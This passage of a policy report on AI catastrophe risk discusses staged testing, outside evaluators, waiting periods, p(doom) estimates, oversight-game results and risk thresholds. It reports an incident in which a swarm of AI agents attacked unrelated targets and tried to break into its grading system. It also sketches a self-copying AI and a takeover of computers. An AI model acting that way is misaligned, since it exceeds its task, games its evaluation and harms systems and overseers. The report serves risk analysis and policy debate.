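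Working in stages means each prediction goes only a little beyond what has been tested, which is valuable when no theory connects one model's behaviour to the next. But each threshold covers an ability people already worry about, such as hacking or designing biological weapons. A model could pass every check and still cause a kind of accident that nobody had listed. The companies would also have to prove that their safeguards work using the kind of test that gave no warning about Mythos 5.

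For reasons like these, some people would rather limit AI research than judge each model. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, favours caps on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. A cap slows research without requiring anyone to know which models are dangerous. It also slows harmless work, and it doesn't show whether existing models are safe.

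### Outsiders inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it with roughly the same access as employees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) compares them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. The evaluators would examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished products, and would report incidents.

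The Hugging Face incident was one of Amodei's main reasons. He describes a swarm of AI agents that attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to break into the system that graded it. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be less than 1 per cent of a year's world output, far below Bostrom's threshold for civilizational devastation, though Amodei expects the possible damage to keep growing. A test in which this happened would be a full-scale one, because the test itself would cause the disaster.

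Outside scrutiny has already been useful, and knowing that somebody else will look can make a company search more thoroughly. Anthropic found its fourth incident while collecting records to share with METR, before METR began its investigation.

However, bringing in another organization adds another place for a misunderstanding, as when tests built by an outside firm were connected to the internet by mistake. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that the arrangement with METR also raised questions about independence. METR has the access that Anthropic agrees to give it, whereas bank supervisors work for a government and have legal powers. The agreement to investigate the incidents initially ran for eight weeks, and any extension needed both sides' consent.

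### A wait of 60 to 90 days

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. Under this proposal, the government could also block a model's training or release if it presented an unacceptable risk.

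The speed limit is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The aim is to prevent a chain in which each AI builds its successor before people understand the current one.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that if the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has already agreed to try a 14-day wait, which Lifland expects to delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four if the company keeps to it throughout. These are middle estimates from very wide ranges.

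A one-off delay has much less effect than a waiting period, because a waiting period applies again to each new model. Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by six weeks, but other research continued, and in Lifland's model the postponement delays dangerous abilities by only two or three days.

The growth model of Li, Gao and colleagues supports this. With a three-month delay, the logarithm of software quality eventually doubled about every six months. The doubling time is proportional to the delay, so it would fall to about one month if the only delay were 14 days. Growth would still accelerate with either delay.

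Waiting helps only if people use the time to look for problems. Suppose a company monitored 100,000 varied tasks a day for 90 days and saw no failures. By the rule of three, the failure rate under those conditions would be below about one in 3 million. But that calculation assumes monitors recognize every failure. Anthropic's April incident went unnoticed for about three months and its January incident for at least six, so a 90-day wait could easily have ended before anyone knew something was wrong.

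### Would the rules protect the companies that want them?

David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the biggest companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. VandeHei and Allen report his argument that large laboratories can afford the fixed costs of assessments and audits, especially if they sell a single family of models, but businesses that adapt many small models for their own purposes could not.

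Whether this objection holds depends on which companies the law would cover. Quartz (2026) reports that an earlier Anthropic proposal, from June 2026, applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, at companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. With thresholds like those, a small business adapting a model would pay nothing, but a growing rival just above them would pay a larger share of its budget than Anthropic would. Exempting small models also leaves a gap, because people can download some of them and remove the safeguards.

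Others question Anthropic's motives. The company had called for a pause in June, days after it confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, and Scientific American reported that sceptics saw such announcements as business strategy. Anthropic may well benefit from a reputation for caution, which is a good reason for someone other than the companies to set the tests. The rules could still make accidents less likely even if they also benefit Anthropic.

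Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Some critics thought the proposals were too weak. Lifland supports the assessments, audits and evaluators, but wants to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. He doubts that a year or two of extra work would show how to make superintelligence safe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls even the safety standard that Anthropic hopes others will copy "woefully inadequate".

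Lifland's position resembles the advice on mirror bacteria, which is not to build the dangerous thing until there is strong evidence that it is safe. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build the most powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. He also believes companies can build it safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Abstaining is easier with mirror bacteria, since they would take years to develop and nobody's income depends on them yet.

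### Gradual deployment as a test

The case for releasing AI gradually is that ordinary use tests it better than any laboratory can. Millions of people try things no tester would have imagined, under real conditions rather than simulated ones. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, its faults should appear while they can still do little damage, and most of what people learn should apply to the next model. OpenAI has defended this approach for years, and Google DeepMind's safety plan also relies on small steps.

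Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to show the faults that matter. Studying them to understand those faults was like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". The discovery of Mythos 5's recklessness is an example, since researchers could hardly have studied that behaviour in a model unable to work alone for ten hours.

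Gradual release works well for faults that appear early. Suppose a fault causes harm once in 100,000 tasks, and each generation of AI can do ten times as much damage as the one before. If the fault exists from the first generation, a million tasks will reveal it about ten times while the damage is still minor. If it depends on an ability that first appears in the fifth generation, it will cause no accidents in the first four, and the first accident will be 10,000 times as harmful as it would have been in the first generation.

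It also requires that people can survive each failure and notice it in time. A website that gives bad advice meets these conditions, but a self-copying organism or a Type-0 vulnerability might not.

Companies may also stop releasing their strongest systems. According to VandeHei and Allen, many people who work at OpenAI and Anthropic think it is no longer safe to release the most capable models the two companies have built. If companies withhold those models but use them for research, the models that help build the next generation will have far fewer users to expose their faults than the weaker models available to the public. A waiting period could partly correct this by letting people use a new model for ordinary work before it influences its successor, but only if the model is safe enough to release.

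## Attempts to calculate the risk before AGI is built

If a test could itself cause the disaster, people have to work out the risk beforehand, as the physicists did in the 1940s. In 2025 Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who had studied survivors' bias with Bostrom, called on each AI company to calculate the probability that humans lose control of a superintelligence, which he calls the Compton constant. In remarks quoted in PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*, he said that it isn't enough for companies to feel good about their systems and that they "have to calculate the percentage."

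Tegmark estimates the risk at about 90 per cent, based on simplified games in which weaker AI models try to keep stronger ones under control. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark wrote with his students, reports the results. At one fixed gap in ability, control failed between 86 and 91 per cent of the time in three of the games. It failed 48 per cent of the time in the fourth, where the weaker model could have succeeded half the time by guessing. The failure rates rose as the stronger models improved.

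Engels and colleagues call their work a small first step and say a realistic estimate would need more realistic tests. Tegmark has described the results more confidently. In a November 2025 debate hosted by Liron Shapira, he said control failed 92 per cent of the time in the most optimistic scenario, which doesn't match the 48 per cent. He also said that his estimate of over 90 per cent assumed no regulation, and that he was quite optimistic because he expected governments to act.

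The Compton constant also leaves out many of the accidents this report covers, because it measures whether people can control an AI that works against them. Even if the constant were zero, an obedient AI could still design something like ice-nine by accident.

The figure attributed to Compton is unreliable too. Engels and colleagues give it as 3 in 100,000, ten times the 3 in a million in Pearl Buck's account, and call the story apocryphal. The physicists did calculate a safety factor, but only for one particular reaction, and not the overall probability of a catastrophe.

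### Why the physicists could calculate and AI developers can't

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller worked from laws that experiments had already confirmed. They could use the masses of the nuclei to calculate how much energy a reaction releases, and the theory of electromagnetism to calculate how fast hot electrons radiate. Physicists had good reason to trust these laws at temperatures that nobody had yet produced.

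AI researchers have no comparable laws. They can predict fairly well how a model's errors in predicting text will shrink as they add computing power, but not which abilities or behaviors will appear. They also lack data because, as AI Impacts points out, no human has ever dealt with an intelligence more capable than all humans.

Some mathematicians hope to develop the missing theory. In September 2026 Jacob Tsimerman announced the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. He had won a Fields Medal that summer and had co-written the scenario in which solar panels replace farmland. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) describes joining the institute's advisory panel without knowing how much to worry. Gowers thinks the work is worthwhile even if it lowers the chance of extinction by only 0.1 percentage points, because that would save over eight million lives on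 average. But Tsimerman expects that a treaty slowing AI development would do far more for safety than a better theory, especially in the short term.

The physicists also had a single mechanism to examine. Air contains only a few kinds of nucleus, so they could check them all and identify the most dangerous reaction. If nitrogen could not keep burning even under assumptions that exaggerated the danger, the less energetic reactions were no threat.

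AGI has no single worst case that covers all the others. Someone might prove that runaway AI research is impossible, but this would be no evidence about whether an AI could design a dangerous organism by accident. Each route to catastrophe needs its own calculation, and nobody can be sure that the list of routes is complete.

Finally, the physicists could choose pessimistic assumptions because they knew which direction was worse. A larger cross section, for example, could only produce more heat. With AI, it is often unclear which assumption is pessimistic. A more capable model is more likely to detect a side effect of its plan, but its mistakes can cause more damage. Faster research brings both hazards and defences sooner.

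Pessimistic assumptions may produce a useless result even when it is clear which direction is pessimistic. The 1946 calculation was reassuring because losses still exceeded gains under such assumptions. In the growth equation for AI research, taking *r* from the top of its estimated range makes software quality infinite within eight months. This shows only that the evidence is too weak to exclude an intelligence explosion, not that one will happen.

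### Was the Trinity test a gamble?

People who want AI companies to slow down often cite the Trinity test as a warning. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) quotes the last page of LA-602, which calls further work "highly desirable", and compares it with OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI wrote that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, but that "further research is needed" to understand these risks. Häggström argues that in both cases the people in charge went ahead without settling their doubts.

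Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, made a similar comparison in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that AI company employees published in July 2026. Zhao fears that competition with China will push people into "terribly excessive safety risks", just as Manhattan Project scientists tested their bomb despite thinking that it might ignite the oxygen in the air. One of Zhao's examples is that deploying AI without proper safeguards could destroy key infrastructure as a side effect.

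Both versions get some of the history wrong. Zhao names oxygen instead of nitrogen, and Häggström writes as though LA-602 came before the Trinity test.

The more serious objection is that the physicists had ruled the danger out. On this view, the episode is an example of scientists checking a danger before they acted, and people are wrong to cite it as a gamble with everyone's lives.

Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, physicists had come close to ruling out the possibility that it would ignite the atmosphere, though some key measurements were still missing. AI developers have no comparable calculation, so the quality of the physicists' work is no reason to feel reassured about AI. Anyone who thinks that the calculation justified the test should want something similar before a company builds superintelligence.

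### Estimates from 0.01 to 99.99 per cent

Without a calculation, people rely on judgement. AI researchers call a personal estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe "p(doom)". The estimates below come from the debate, from AI Impacts and from Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, from September 2026.

| Who made the estimate | Estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Dean Ball, who helped draft the US government's AI Action Plan | about 0.01% | AI takes control and kills large numbers of people |
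| Two researchers who call themselves AI optimists | about 1% | Catastrophic AI takeover |
| Median AI researcher in a survey reported in 2023 | 5–10% | Extinction or something similarly bad |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | AI doomsday |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | Catastrophic outcome |
| Elon Musk | around 20% | AI doomsday |
| Max Tegmark | over 90% | Loss of control, if there is no regulation |
| Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher | 99.99% | AI doomsday |

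Axios notes that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of control over society. Some estimates also cover only a set period. Tom's Hardware reports in *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* that an Anthropic safety researcher put the chance that AI could kill everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent.

These numbers are mostly estimates of the risk of AI catastrophes in general, including deliberate attacks and takeovers, and some cover only takeovers. None is an estimate for unforeseen catastrophes. Someone could derive one by also guessing what share of AI catastrophes would be accidents nobody foresaw. For example, a total risk of 10 per cent and a share of one in 20 would give a 0.5 per cent risk of such an accident.

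Hinton is frank about this. "Anybody who estimates probabilities like that is really just making a wild guess," he told CNN.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* goes further and argues that governments should not base policy on such estimates. The essay accepts that concrete evidence of a danger to human survival may come too late to be useful, but it points out that governments have to set priorities and don't worry much about an alien invasion. This is a good reason not to treat 10 per cent as a measurement, but a weaker reason to leave the risk out of policy altogether, because a government that ignores a risk is in effect guessing that it is negligible.

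In a debate with Tegmark, Ball doubted that any leading company would release a model that seemed likely to overthrow the government. Tegmark answered that the makers of thalidomide would not have sold the drug either if they had known it caused severe birth defects. Tegmark has the better argument about unforeseen catastrophes, because a company will hold back a dangerous model only if it notices the danger.

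Ball also argued that people who imagine risks tend to overstate them because they forget that society adapts. He said that people shown the AI tools of 2025 five years earlier would have expected them to ruin elections and put all software engineers out of work. That is reasonable evidence about harms that build up slowly, but weak evidence about a harm that is over before anyone can adapt.

### Multiplying uncertain steps

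Splitting the path to catastrophe into steps and estimating each one can improve on a single guess. Bates used conditional probabilities to do this for an AGI that gets out of control in *Dissolving AI Risk*, an entry in a Future Fund contest. The best estimate was about 1.6 per cent, but Bates considered this average misleading because the uncertainty in such calculations spans several orders of magnitude.

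Suppose a catastrophe requires four steps, and experts can't tell whether each has a 10 or a 90 per cent chance of happening. If both values are equally likely for each step, independently of the others, the average chance of catastrophe is 0.5⁴, or 6.25 per cent. But in 11 of the 16 possible combinations, the chance is below 1 per cent. The single combination in which all four steps are likely accounts for about two-thirds of the average.

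Bates therefore prefers to say that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, under 3 per cent. That can be true, but decisions about how much to spend on prevention should still use the average, because nobody knows which world we are in. The spread shows where research would help most. In the example, learning that one step had a 10 per cent chance would cut the average from 6.25 to 1.25 per cent.

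This method can only include paths that somebody has thought of. It also tends to make a disaster look less likely as the analyst adds steps, unless the analyst also adds the other ways to reach the same result.

### How much risk would be acceptable?

Engineers in other industries work to numerical limits on risk. Engels and colleagues cite two from the United States: aircraft should have a fatality rate below 1 in 100,000 per flight hour, and a nuclear reactor should have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of damage to its core. A group of 100 reactors right at that limit would have about one damaged core per century.

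Engels and colleagues say that the US "requires" this of reactors, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) treats the figure as a subsidiary objective. It uses its safety goals as general guidance and does not base specific licensing decisions on them. According to NRC (1997), its staff had not attached confidence levels to the goals in practice. So even after decades of reactor operation, the regulator did not treat such a calculation as a pass-or-fail test.

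The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed a much looser limit for AI. In 2023 he wrote that his "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction he would accept in exchange for the benefits of AI, might be as high as 2 per cent. With eight billion people alive, a 2 per cent risk amounts to 160 million expected deaths. A reactor that just met the NRC's objective would have a 0.4 per cent chance of core damage over a 40-year working life, a fifth of the chance of extinction that Aaronson might accept.

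Aaronson's reason is that humanity faces other threats and AI might save us from them. If those threats had a 5 per cent chance of wiping us out and AI would halve it, building AI with a 2 per cent risk of its own would be slightly safer than going without. But people could also build AI later and more carefully, so taking the risk now makes sense only if a delay would add more risk from the other threats than it removed from AI.

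Amodei and Musk run companies that build leading AI models, and their estimates are at least five times Aaronson's limit. Häggström suggests that one reason company leaders continue may be that they think somebody else will build the technology if they don't, but that belief doesn't reduce the risk.

Häggström also asks who is entitled to accept such a risk. In medicine each patient can refuse a treatment, but if every person on Earth could veto a new technology, almost nothing could go ahead. He would settle for elections in which well-informed voters decided, and says no country has held one.

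### Risks that add up

A limit on risk also needs a defined scope. Häggström warns that if 2 per cent were acceptable for one model, companies might apply it separately to the next model and to every rival's model. To measure how such risks accumulate, Engels and colleagues use a "control half-life", the time it takes for the chance of still being in control to fall to one half. The table assumes one release every six months, each with the same independent risk.

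| Risk per release | Releases until the chance of safety falls to half | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.1 | 19 months |
| 10% | 6.6 | 3.3 years |
| 2% | 34 | 17 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,900 | 3,500 years |
| 3 in a million | 231,000 | 116,000 years |

Aaronson meant his 2 per cent to cover AI development as a whole. To stay within it over 34 releases, companies would have to keep the risk from each below about 1 in 1,700. The physicists' problem was easier because one calculation covered every bomb that could not heat enough air. Each new AI model can do things that its predecessors could not, so an earlier calculation may not apply to it.

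### Bounding one mechanism at a time

Aircraft designers divide a safety target among individual failures, as the International Federation of Airworthiness describes, instead of trying to calculate the chance of every possible crash at once. Failures of an aircraft's own systems had been causing about a tenth of accidents, or four in every 10 million flight hours. Regulators set a goal of less than one in the same number of hours. Perhaps 100 separate failures could cause a fatal accident in a large aircraft, so each may happen no more than once in a billion hours.

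AI developers could calculate a safety factor like the one in LA-602, the ratio of losses to gains, for the mechanisms they know about. One example is an AI model that copies itself from computer to computer, as Morris's worm did. If each copy made one new copy every 10 days, and defenders found and deleted a copy after four days on average, the safety factor would be 2.5 and the copies would die out. Researchers could estimate both numbers on an isolated network. If a new model copied itself every three days and deletion still took four, the safety factor would fall to 0.75 and the copies would multiply.

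Hardware also sets an upper limit. If each copy needed eight powerful chips and the world had 20 million of them, no more than 2.5 million copies could run at once, whatever the model's goals or abilities. Someone might lower the limit to 25,000 by assuming that only 1 per cent of the chips were poorly guarded, but that figure would be much less secure, because it depends on how good the model is at breaking into computers. Even the higher limit would fail if a smaller version of the model could run on ordinary laptops. (These numbers are only illustrative.)

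Calculating the risk is most promising for physical hazards such as vacuum decay, because AI can't change the laws of physics. For AI research that speeds itself up, the 2026 calculations by Li, Gao and colleagues are a start. They show which numbers researchers most need to measure, as the 1946 report did for nitrogen fusion, but they don't give a reliable probability.

Limiting the total risk is harder than limiting the risk from each known mechanism, because the list of mechanisms may be incomplete. Suppose society would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an AI catastrophe, and experts had shown that each of 50 known mechanisms had less than a 1 in a million chance per year of causing one. Together, the known mechanisms would account for less than half of the acceptable risk. Whether the total was acceptable would then depend on the mechanisms missing from the list. Aircraft designers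 can use a long record of accident investigations to find missing mechanisms, but AGI developers would have almost no such record at first.

Calculating the risk of each failure separately can also miss a shared cause. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on analysing aircraft system failures, *AC 25.1309-1B*, covers shared causes as well as individual ones, because a single event can disable several systems at once. If a company used one AI model to design a product, check it for side effects and monitor its use, multiplying the separate failure rates would make the product look far safer than it was.

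In the debate, Tegmark proposed starting with one light requirement. Before launching a system, companies would have to make a good quantitative case that it won't overthrow the US government. He compared this to the trials that drug companies must run before selling a new medicine. Ball replied that such rules lock in the assumptions of the time when they are written. American drug trials, for example, measure average results across large groups, which works badly for treatments designed for one patient.

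Ball's objection applies especially to unforeseen hazards. If the law told companies to calculate the chance that an AI would seize power, they would focus on that number and might put little effort into dangers that nobody had named. A better rule would keep the list of mechanisms open and provide money for outsiders to add to it, much like the second team that Calogero proposed for colliders.
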